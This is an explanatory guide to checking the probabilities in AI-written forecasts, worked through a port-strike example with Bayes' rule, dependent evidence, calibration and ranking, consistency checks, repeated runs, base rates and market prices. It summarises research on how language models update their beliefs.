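The brief makes two inferences. The one about the indefinite strike is based on the warning strike, the adjourned talks, the president's promise, the members' meeting and the record of three indefinite strikes after ten warning strikes. The unstated assumption is that members will approve an indefinite strike in time for it to begin by 31 March.

None of the premises establishes that. The president described what the next stage would be like but left the members to decide whether there would be one. A union that wanted a better offer would make the same threat, and negotiators who expected to settle could also adjourn. Without a probability, the most the report can conclude is that the union is threatening an indefinite strike and its members will decide whether to hold one. The record of ten earlier strikes can also support a probability, if the rules and the parties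 haven't changed much since.

For exports, the premise is that the port handles 40% of the country's grain exports. Concluding that a strike there would halt all grain exports assumes that the other 60% would stop too. The strike could stop any of that 60% only if it spread or disrupted exports elsewhere, and the file has no evidence of either. Even the 40% might not stop completely, since exporters could send some grain through other ports.

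The reviewer can replace "The union will therefore call an indefinite strike by 31 March, which will halt the country's grain exports" with:

> The union is threatening an indefinite strike, and its members will decide whether to call one. A strike that closed the port would interrupt up to 40% of the country's grain exports, or less if exporters could use other ports.

The 85% forecast stays in the draft as a separate sentence until the reviewer checks the number. The reviewer should also ask for the research trace to see whether the system looked for the date of the members' meeting. If the members don't meet until April, the forecast for 31 March will almost certainly fail, even if they then vote to strike.

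## Separating the direction of an inference from its degree of certainty

The reviewer has corrected the facts in the port-strike brief and narrowed its conclusions, but the 85% forecast is still in the draft. Its direction is right, but the evidence might justify 85% or only 45%, and the reviewer needs to do some arithmetic to tell which.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that an event happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7, and odds of 3 to 7 convert back to a probability of 3/(3 + 7). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

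$$\text{later odds} = \text{earlier odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose union leaders threaten a total stoppage before 80% of indefinite strikes, but also in 40% of disputes that end without an indefinite strike. A threat then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds of an indefinite strike.

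The direction of an inference depends only on whether the likelihood ratio is above 1, which makes the claim more likely, or below 1, which makes it less likely. The degree depends on how far the ratio is from 1. Ratios of 1.1 and 100 both make the claim more likely, but a ratio of 1.1 barely changes the forecast, while a ratio of 100 can make an unlikely claim very likely.

Percentage points are a poor measure of degree, because the same evidence moves different starting probabilities by different amounts. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises 30% to 46%, but it raises 2% to only about 4% and 90% to about 95%.

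For the port strike, the base rate of three in ten gives starting odds of 3 to 7. All ten of those disputes began with a warning strike, so the reviewer can't use the current warning strike to raise the odds again. The new evidence is the news agency's story about the adjourned talks and the president's threat. If that story has a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds become 6 to 7, a probability of about 46%.

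Three outlets carried the story. A system that treated the reprints as three independent reports would double the odds three times, to 24 to 7. That is a probability of 77%, which is 31 points higher than if the system had counted the story once.

### The ratio that a forecast implies

Even that mistake doesn't produce 85%. To find out what would, the reviewer can run the formula backwards, dividing the odds of the stated probability $p$ by the odds of the base rate $b$:

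$$\text{implied ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{b/(1-b)} = \frac{0.85/0.15}{0.30/0.70} \approx 13$$

The system may have produced 85% without calculating a likelihood ratio. But if 30% is the right starting point, only evidence with a ratio of about 13 justifies 85%, and the reviewer can ask whether this evidence is that strong.

The record of earlier disputes helps answer this. Suppose a similar threat preceded all three indefinite strikes. A ratio of 13 would then require such threats in no more than about 8% of the seven disputes that ended without an indefinite strike, which is about half a dispute. If the reviewer finds even one of those seven in which a union leader promised a total stoppage and then settled, the highest ratio this record can support is 7, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

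The brief was therefore right to go above 30% and wrong to reach 85%, at least without evidence that isn't in the file.

### When the ratio is disputed

The story's ratio of 2 is also a judgement rather than a figure from the file. A colleague who takes the president's words more seriously might prefer 4. Before arguing about it, the reviewer can check how much the disagreement matters.

| Likelihood ratio of the story | Probability of an indefinite strike |
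|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 13 | 85% |

A grain trader who would book space at another port only if the chance of a strike exceeded 60% needs a ratio above 3.5. Two colleagues who disagree about whether the ratio is 1.5 or 3 don't need to resolve their disagreement, because the trader wouldn't book the space in either case.

If the disagreement affects a decision, it helps to estimate the two probabilities in the ratio separately. Most people will accept that a union heading for a strike would probably threaten one. They are more likely to disagree about how often a union heading for a settlement makes the same threat, which a reviewer can research by looking at past disputes.

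The base rate needs the same scrutiny, since ten disputes are a small sample. With the ratio held at 2, a base rate of two in ten would give 33% and a base rate of four in ten would give 57%. That range is almost as wide as the one in the table between ratios of 1 and 3. If nobody can narrow the estimates, the report should give a range and name the assumption it depends on.

Asking the AI system for the ratio probably won't settle the dispute. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a set of psychology experiments with GPT-4o and a Claude model. In one experiment, 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o's answers and 95.6% of those from Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio means the model assigned zero probability to the evidence if the claim were false, and it turns any base rate above zero into 100%. In another experiment, the probabilities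 the models reported largely matched what Bayes' rule gives from their own inputs, so a model can do the calculation correctly with a ratio that makes no sense. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may be less extreme, but a reviewer should still get the ratio from past cases where possible.

### Strength and weight

People had trouble judging degrees of certainty long before AI systems wrote forecasts. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) summarises experiments on this by Tversky and his former student Dale Griffin, which they published in 1992 as *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. They distinguish the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how much it should count. In a letter of recommendation, strength is the warmth of the praise and weight is the credibility of the writer. In a survey, strength is the proportion who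 gave an answer and weight is the number of people asked.

Griffin and Tversky found that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence and too little to its weight. This makes them overconfident when the evidence is striking but thin, and underconfident when it is plentiful but unremarkable.

Twelve heads in twenty tosses can be better evidence that a coin favors heads than three heads in three tosses, even though three out of three looks more impressive. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds that it is the 60% coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Three heads in three tosses give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. Twelve heads in twenty tosses give odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 to 1, because heads outnumber tails by four.

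The same theory explains two older findings that seemed to conflict. Tversky points out that people changed their minds too little when they saw large samples with moderate results, and drew bold conclusions when they saw fairly strong effects in small samples. He and Griffin also had people predict choices in a game of cooperation. Participants were significantly overconfident in their predictions about someone they had met briefly and slightly underconfident in their predictions about themselves.

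The president's promise that the next stage will be total has high strength as evidence, but its weight is low because it is a bargaining threat from someone who doesn't make the decision. A forecaster who responded mainly to the drama would set the probability too high, though the brief doesn't show whether that happened here.

### Weak and strong signals

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) offers a related explanation. In its model, people can usually tell which direction a piece of news should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea of how far. They know this estimate is rough, so they adjust it towards a moderate value. As a result, they react too much to weak news and too little to strong news.

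In one experiment, 500 people each saw a single card from one of two decks and estimated the probability that it came from each. The green deck had more spades and the purple deck had more diamonds. Almost everyone adjusted their estimates in the right direction. When the decks were nearly identical, so a card revealed very little, participants treated the card as if it were about twice as strong a signal as it was. When the decks were very different, they adjusted too little.

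In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as an imaginary game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket matters little, and underreacted in the fourth. Prices in sports betting markets and for options on American shares similarly moved too much long before the outcome and too little, or about the right amount, shortly before it.

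For the markets, nobody knew the correct probability at each moment, so Augenblick and colleagues used a different test. A forecaster who keeps changing a probability should, on average, be learning something, and should therefore be getting closer to 0% or 100%. For a series of forecasts of one event, from $p_0$ to $p_T$:

$$\text{movement} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - p_{t-1})^2 \qquad \text{uncertainty reduction} = p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)$$

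If the forecaster updates correctly, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average over many events. More movement than uncertainty reduction is a sign of overreaction, and less is a sign of underreaction. A system whose weekly forecasts went from 30% to 60%, back to 30%, up to 60% and back to 30% would have a movement of 0.36 and no reduction in uncertainty. One such series could be bad luck, but fifty would suggest that the system overreacts to minor news. An organisation that orders regular updates could run this test without waiting for the outcomes.

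The theory doesn't readily explain the jump to 85% in the port strike forecast. Participants in the card experiment overreacted only when a card favoured its deck by less than 60 to 40, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The news agency's story has a ratio of 2, so a forecaster who behaved like the participants would have moved the forecast too little in response to the story alone. The point where overreaction turns into underreaction may well be different for news stories, but excessive attention to the president's words or repeated counting of the same story would explain the jump better. Augenblick and colleagues also list exceptions to their theory, such as people who ignore very weak news altogether.

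### How language models update

Language models usually get the direction of an inference right in simple cases. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models short everyday scenarios with a conclusion that might be true, then added one sentence that human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening that conclusion. For instance, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The average shift was in the right direction for all 15 model configurations, ranging from 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points.

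Jhang also introduced the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned. This reduced the average movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. A smaller movement is reasonable, because hearsay deserves less weight than established fact. But in the configurations where Jhang examined this, the wording also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction. Doubt about a source should move the likelihood ratio toward 1 but not past it, unless the source tends to say the opposite of the truth. The annotators had marked only direction, so Jhang makes no claim about whether the movements were the right size.

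Studies that measure the size of forecast changes have reached different results. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave models questions from Metaculus with and without a relevant news item, in 1,613 pairings. They compared each change in the models' forecasts with the change in Metaculus users' forecasts. The models' forecasts often moved in the right direction, but much less than the users' forecasts did.

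This is weaker evidence of underreaction than it appears. The models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and may not be much like today's leading systems. The comparison also seems to favour the human forecasters, who could read everything published between the question date and the date of the news item, while a model received one title and headline. A model that responded perfectly to the headline might still have changed its forecast less than people who had followed the story for weeks.

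*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) avoids that problem by comparing each model's belief updates with the updates its own probabilities imply. All the models tested updated too little, though larger ones were more consistent with Bayes' theorem.

Other experiments found the opposite. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose batches of experiments and revised their beliefs as results came in. All of them overreacted to the new data on every dataset. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tested how a model responds to advice about a question it has already answered. Advice against the answer changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have changed an ideal Bayesian's, while supporting advice changed it 1.095 times as much. A reviewer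 who tells a system that its forecast looks too high may therefore get a number that is too low, so it is safer to ask for the reasons and do the arithmetic separately.

The order of the evidence can also affect a model's forecast, although multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order. In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models' conviction probabilities depended on whether strong or weak evidence came first. Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule didn't remove the effect. A reviewer with access to the system can test for this by reordering the evidence in the source file and running the forecast again.

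These results rule out a standard correction for AI forecasts. Taking ten points off every forecast would help in some tasks and do harm in others, so the reviewer has to look at the evidence behind each number. The results don't establish that models share the human pattern of overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones.

### Dependent evidence

The port-strike calculation counted the three reprints as either three reports or one. Many cases fall in between. For instance, three reporters might each interview a different union official after the same president had briefed all three officials. Each interview adds some evidence, but less than an independent source would.

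For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, there is a simple formula for how many independent reports $k$ dependent ones are worth:

$$\text{effective number} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the reports' errors. Three reports count as three independent reports if $\rho$ is 0, as one and a half if it is 0.5, and as one if it is 1.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out how many independent reports a set of agreeing reports is worth when each gives a yes-or-no answer and is right 65% of the time. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, which is close enough to 2 to apply their results to the port strike. If three agreeing reports are worth $n$ independent ones, their combined ratio is about $2^n$.

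| Correlation between the reports | Independent reports that three are worth | Probability of an indefinite strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 51% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 46% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of having three reports. The reprints belong in the bottom row because they copy one story. The three interviews would belong somewhere in the middle.

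Telling an AI system to count each source only once is an obvious precaution, but it can make the system's answers less accurate. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four models in a setting where they could calculate the exact answer. In one condition, three reports carried the same source label but had independent errors, so all three should have counted. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases. Their answers were almost exactly right without it and typically about 21 percentage points off with it. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent, but more accurate when the correlation between them was 0.6 or more. The fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, became slightly more accurate even when the reports were independent, although its answers matched the instruction in only 165 of the 744 cases.

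So whether the instruction helps depends on both the model and how closely the reports are related, and a reviewer has to trace the reports to their origin to find out how they are related. Software can't easily do this by comparing texts. *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a study of duplicated news, found that independent reports of an event score nearly as close to the original story on standard similarity measures as rewrites of it do. Shao and colleagues also told their models in the prompt how dependent the reports were, which is information that news readers lack.

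The same problem arises when an organisation asks several AI systems for a second opinion. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that three agents that share a model family, a collection of documents or a tool may provide much less independent information than three separate sources would. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models from different companies forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over a typical single model.

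The formula above uses the correlation between errors, but 0.943 is the correlation between forecasts, which can agree because they all correctly pick the favourite. The figure therefore doesn't show that seven models are barely better than one. Still, the tiny gain from averaging suggests that the models made many of the same mistakes. If seven systems all give the port strike 85%, the reviewer should treat their agreement as much weaker evidence than seven independent forecasts would provide.

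### Good ranking, wrong level

A set of forecasts can be far too high and still put events in a useful order. The usual measure of ordering is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one event that happened and one that didn't, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the event that happened had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{yes}} > p_{\text{no}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{yes}} = p_{\text{no}})$$

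An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecast probabilities, so a forecaster who gave 90%, 80% and 70% would get the same score with 9%, 8% and 7%.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then attempted them all. Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight conjectures that someone had already settled and five whose wording was faulty.

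For the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, but it solved only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
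| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The AUROC was 0.714, so a conjecture that the model solved had a higher forecast than one it didn't solve about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only a few would have done better to start with the highest forecasts, while ignoring the percentages themselves.

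Expressing the forecasts as odds shows how both results can be true. Dividing the odds of every forecast by 14 would reduce the expected number of successes from 54 to about ten and leave the order of the forecasts unchanged. A reviewer would need a track record to find such a correction, and would then have to check that it also worked on new forecasts.

The evidence that the model could rank the conjectures is weaker than the evidence that it was overconfident. Several of the nine successes were closely related, with one argument settling two conjectures and another settling three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links in an exploratory analysis, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected from random ranking. They also don't report how much effort the model put into each conjecture. If it worked harder on those it had rated highly,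 the extra effort could explain some of the ordering.

The selection probably also exaggerated the overconfidence. The model chose conjectures because it thought it could settle them, and conjectures chosen this way tend to be ones whose chances of success were overestimated. This is little excuse for forecasts that implied six times as many successes as there were. Still, the same model might be less overconfident about questions that someone else chose.

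In the World Cup study, the order was informative on much more data. Besides probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, each model gave a confidence score between 0 and 1 for its forecast as a whole. Schröder and colleagues ranked these scores separately for each model and type of prompt, since one model's 0.8 may be another's 0.6. From the lowest-confidence group to the highest, the share of matches in which the most probable result came true rose from 49.8% to 73.1%. The Brier score improved from 0.620 to 0.423. (With three possible results, this score runs from 0 to 2, and equal probabilities for all three would get 0.667.)

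Forecasts with higher confidence scores were better, but the score was not a calibrated probability of being right. The win, draw and loss probabilities were better calibrated, with no consistent bias upwards or downwards. Some of the link between confidence and forecast quality may arise because matches with an obvious favourite are easier to forecast and also get higher confidence scores. A reviewer shouldn't read "confidence: 0.8" in an AI report as an 80% chance of being right, but can reasonably spend more time on forecasts that the same system gave lower confidence scores.

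The 85% for the port strike might be useful in the same way. If the system gave 85% to a strike at this port and 40% to one at another, a grain trader might sensibly prepare for the strike at this port first, even without believing either number.

### Updates that are too small

The opposite error is to find good evidence and then barely change the forecast. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes cases from FutureSearch's audit of its Claude Opus 4.6 agent. In one case, the agent forecast turnout in New York's mayoral election and relied too heavily on the low turnout of earlier elections. Its rationale also included a calculation that pointed to higher turnout. About 1.1 million people had voted in the primary, and general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million, just above the threshold of 1.3 million. The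 agent called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a 25% chance of passing the threshold.

Schwarz thinks the agent reached the right conclusion and then backed away from it. This is partly fair. An unstable ratio could be too low as easily as too high, so instability is a reason to stay near 50% and can't by itself justify 25%. But the calculated 1.34 million is only 3% above the threshold, which supports a probability slightly over 50%. The estimate was also far below the actual turnout, which exceeded 2 million.

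Another question was whether the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution, without an American veto, by the end of 2025. The agent identified a plausible route, a US-sponsored resolution endorsing the United States' own peace plan. It cited an earlier resolution that had passed this way and noted Russia's public support for the plan, but put the probability at only 8%. On 17 November the council adopted Resolution 2803 by that route, with 13 votes in favour, none against and two abstentions.

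A reviewer could have questioned the 8% forecast before the vote. If an American-sponsored resolution had a 90% chance of passing, the forecast implied at most about a 9% chance that the United States would sponsor one. The reviewer could then have asked why a government with a plan, a precedent and Russian support would be so unlikely to try.

Schwarz calls these forecasts underconfident because the agent put too little trust in its own analysis. In the terms used here, a forecast of 8% is overconfident if the evidence supported 40%, because it is too close to 0%. The two descriptions are compatible because an agent that starts near 0% and updates too little remains too certain that the event won't happen.

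The same agent also moved its probabilities too far on other questions. It gave an 85% chance that Argentina's peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year. It wrote seven paragraphs on reasons for a fall and one bullet point on the chance that an election eleven days later would reverse the trend. President Milei's party won, the peso jumped by about 10% the next day, and its loss by the end of the year was about 5%.

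These cases can't show how often updates are too small, because Schwarz took them from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. An 8% forecast can appear on such a list only if the event happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 8% to a hundred events will see about eight of them happen, and those eight will be among the forecaster's worst scores. Schwarz also suggests that training models to avoid overconfidence may have made them too cautious, which is plausible, but he hasn't tested it. The cases can still help a reviewer spot a calculation or precedent in the rationale that the final number doesn't seem to reflect.

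### A remedy for each kind of error

The reviewer can now replace the 85% in the port-strike brief:

> There is a roughly even chance (about 46%) that the union will call an indefinite strike by 31 March. This estimate starts from the record of ten earlier warning strikes, with one news agency's report counted once. The probability could be between 30% and 63%, depending on how much weight the report deserves.

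Even 46% may be too high for that deadline, because the file doesn't record how soon the three earlier indefinite strikes followed the warning strikes. The reviewer should also ask whoever ran the system about this timing.

The grid below uses the same starting point of 30% and assumes a ratio of 2 is fair. "Too weak" means the forecast moved too little from the base rate. The reviewer should check direction before degree, because strengthening an update in the wrong direction makes the forecast worse.

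| | Degree too strong | Degree fair | Degree too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction right** | Example: 85%. Calculate the implied ratio, look for evidence counted twice, and lower the forecast to what the evidence supports. | Example: 46%. Keep the number, and record the base rate and ratio behind it. | Example: 33%. Look for evidence that the rationale mentions and then ignores. Raise the forecast unless there is a good reason for the gap. |
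| **Direction wrong** | Example: 3%. Return to the base rate, recheck the facts and the inference, and rebuild the forecast from there. | Example: 18%. The system has probably read the evidence backwards. Confirm this, then replace the ratio of 1/2 with 2. | Example: 27%. Correct the direction first, then estimate the ratio afresh. The number looks harmless, but the faulty reasoning may affect other forecasts. |

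## Testing a forecast before the outcome is known

The reviewer has lowered the port-strike forecast from 85% to about 46%, but a grain trader has to decide whether to book space at another port before anyone knows if the union will strike. Most readers have to judge a forecast before the outcome is known. A reviewer can test it by checking the system's answers to related questions, running the system again, comparing the number with a base rate or a market price, and looking in the rationale for ways the forecast could be wrong. These tests can expose a bad forecast, but passing all of them doesn't prove that a forecast is good.

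### Logical consistency

Probabilities for related events must be consistent. Suppose the reviewer asks the system a separate question, and it gives a 70% chance that the union will call an indefinite strike by 30 April. That contradicts the 85% for 31 March, because any strike called by 31 March has also been called by 30 April. The table lists this rule and four others, each with invented answers that break it.

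| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | Strike 85%, no strike 25% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | "Call an indefinite strike" 85%, "call a strike with no end date" 70% |
| A longer window is at least as likely as a shorter one inside it | By 31 March 85%, by 30 April 70% |
| $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$ | Strike 85%, port closes if there is a strike 50%, strike and closure 60% (should be 42.5%) |
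| $P(A) = P(A \mid B)P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)P(\text{not } B)$ | Members approve 60%, strike if they approve 90%, strike if they don't 10%, strike overall 85% (should be 58%) |

The law of total probability, in the last row, requires the most questions to check. It also breaks the forecast into parts that someone could research, such as how often the members have approved strikes before.

Small mismatches are normal, since a system rarely gives exactly the same number twice. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure their size by treating the probabilities as betting prices and calculating the profit that an opponent could guarantee. For an event with probability $p$ and its negation with probability $q$, the guaranteed profit is

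$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

They count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about the score for forecasting 50% for an event and 60% for its negation. The formula also works for the two strike deadlines. A 70% chance of a strike by 30 April leaves a 30% chance of no strike by then, and putting 85% and 30% into the formula gives 0.033, more than three times the threshold. Errors near 0% and 100% count for more. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its negation total 90%, which is as far from 100% as the 110% total in the first example, but they score 0.057.

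The reviewer should ask the related question in a new session. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about related future events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in only 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one of 30. A model with its first answer in context can make the second one consistent with it, which helps in a finished report but hides the inconsistency the reviewer is looking for. Differences in how researchers ask may also help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events correctly.

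### Whether inconsistency predicts error

Paleka and colleagues ran ten consistency checks on forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions that had already resolved. A positive correlation in the table means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
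|---|---|---|
| Event and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| One event implies another (as with deadlines) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of inconsistency gave combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Checking an event against its negation is the easiest test to run, but its results were not reliably related to accuracy. The conditional check was a much better indicator of accuracy, perhaps because passing it requires some understanding of how two events are connected.

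These correlations compare whole systems, so they are more useful for choosing a system than for judging one forecast. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the pattern. They also tested only a few AI forecasters, all of which are now old. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) also found a positive correlation in forecasts of stock returns, though models differed more in consistency than in accuracy.

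*Latent Coherence* (2026) comes closer to what a reviewer with a single report needs. It tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability and found that persistent contradictions were specific to particular items and a sign of error. Paleka and colleagues found little relation between following the same law and accuracy, but a check that doesn't separate good systems from bad ones can still identify a system's weaker answers.

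Even when a contradiction reveals an error, it doesn't show which number is wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a system that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Raising the first number, lowering the second or setting both to 45% would remove the contradiction, but the best choice depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. For the port strike, averaging the two forecasts would give a consistent 77.5% for both deadlines, still far above the 46% that the evidence supports for the earlier one.

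A forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong about everything. Answering 50% to every question passes the checks for negation, rewording and total probability. A system would also pass if it gave the port strike an 85% chance of happening by 31 March and a 90% chance by 30 April, and gave a 15% chance of no strike by 31 March, but its confidence would be as unjustified as before.

Forcing a model's forecasts to agree with each other is an unreliable way to improve them. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used in the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues had GPT-5.1 reconcile its own forecasts for groups of related questions. This removed every contradiction, but the Brier score got 4% worse.

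A more successful approach was to train a small model on past outcomes to revise the forecasts, using both the numbers and the reasoning behind them. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions from mid-2026, the model improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. But a version trained without any reward for consistency improved the score by 9.7%, and one that was given ten forecasts of the same question, instead of forecasts of related questions, improved it by 8.9%. Without the written reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from learning to weigh the reasoning, and little from resolving contradictions. A reviewer who finds two conflicting forecasts should compare their rationales before changing either number.

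### Repeated runs

Rerunning the system, as in the wording check, also shows how much a probability varies by chance.

Liptay and colleagues ran their Claude Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 hard questions from Bench to the Future 2, their pastcasting benchmark. For 38% of the questions, the eight forecasts fell on both sides of 50%. The forecasts for a question were still fairly close together, with an average standard deviation of only eight percentage points, and a small change, such as from 46% to 54%, is enough to cross 50%. A reviewer should therefore check how far apart the forecasts are as well as which side of 50% they fall on.

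All eight runs were on the wrong side for 45% of the questions and on the right side for 18%, so when they all agreed, they were wrong about 71% of the time. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions, because Liptay and colleagues chose these 200 partly because another model had scored poorly on them. But the results show that an agent can reach the same wrong answer in all eight runs.

A forecast on the wrong side of 50% isn't always a mistake, since unlikely events sometimes happen. The saved web pages might also have lacked the crucial information, or the question might have been too difficult for the agent. Liptay and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart.

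Two or three runs are too few to show that a forecast is stable. If a system gives a probability above 50% in 70% of its runs, three runs will all fall on the same side of 50% about 37% of the time, compared with 6% for eight runs. When runs disagree, the reviewer can compare the rationales for the highest and lowest forecasts, which will often reveal a source or an assumption that only some of the runs used.

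### Comparison with a base rate

A base rate comes from outside the system, so it can expose an error that every run shares. Before calculating the likelihood ratio implied by the move from 30% to 85%, the reviewer can check whether a small sample might explain the gap.

The 30% is based on only ten earlier warning strikes, so a standard 95% interval for the long-run rate runs from about 11% to 60%. The 85% forecast is well above that range. Chance in the small sample is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and the rationale has to include a reason specific to this dispute. A forecast of 50% would have fallen inside the interval, and the comparison would have been little help in judging it.

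A base rate can't show whether a departure from it is justified, and it depends on which earlier cases the reviewer counts. If four of the ten disputes involved the current union president and three of those four led to an indefinite strike, the rate among them would be 75%. A reviewer looking for a class of cases that supported the forecast could probably find one, so it is better to choose the class before looking at the system's number.

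Matching a base rate doesn't show that a forecast is good. Liptay and colleagues compare one of their agents, which was well calibrated but poor at refinement, to a meteorologist who always forecasts London's average chance of rain.

Asking the system to start from a base rate improves its forecasts slightly at best. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a plain prompt on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. Telling the models to start by considering the historical frequency improved the Brier score by 0.016 in a simple analysis. In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, the improvement was 0.011 and not significant. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made the score worse by 0.030 and moved forecasts further from 50%. Newer models may respond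 differently.

### Comparison with a market price

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and a contract's price serves as a probability. An active market combines the views of many people with money at stake. If traders put a port strike at 40%, a forecast of 85% should rest on information they lack or a good argument that they have misread what they know. The reviewer should check that the market and the forecast use the same deadline and definition, since a price for "any strike this year" would not help test a narrower forecast.

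Agreement with a market is much harder to interpret, because many systems have the market price before they forecast. ForecastBench includes it in the prompt for market questions on its main leaderboard. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) uses the benchmark's public data to calculate the score a forecaster would get by repeating that price unchanged. The scores below are on ForecastBench's index, which is $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$ after adjusting for question difficulty, so higher scores are better.

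| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models appear competent when they are given the market price, but without it they barely beat a forecaster who knows nothing. Even with the price, they would have scored better by copying it exactly. A program that only repeated the price would match or beat 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, using no other information about politics or economics. If nobody runs a market on the port strike, a system that owes its score to copying has no price to copy, and its forecast may be closer in quality to the second row than the third.

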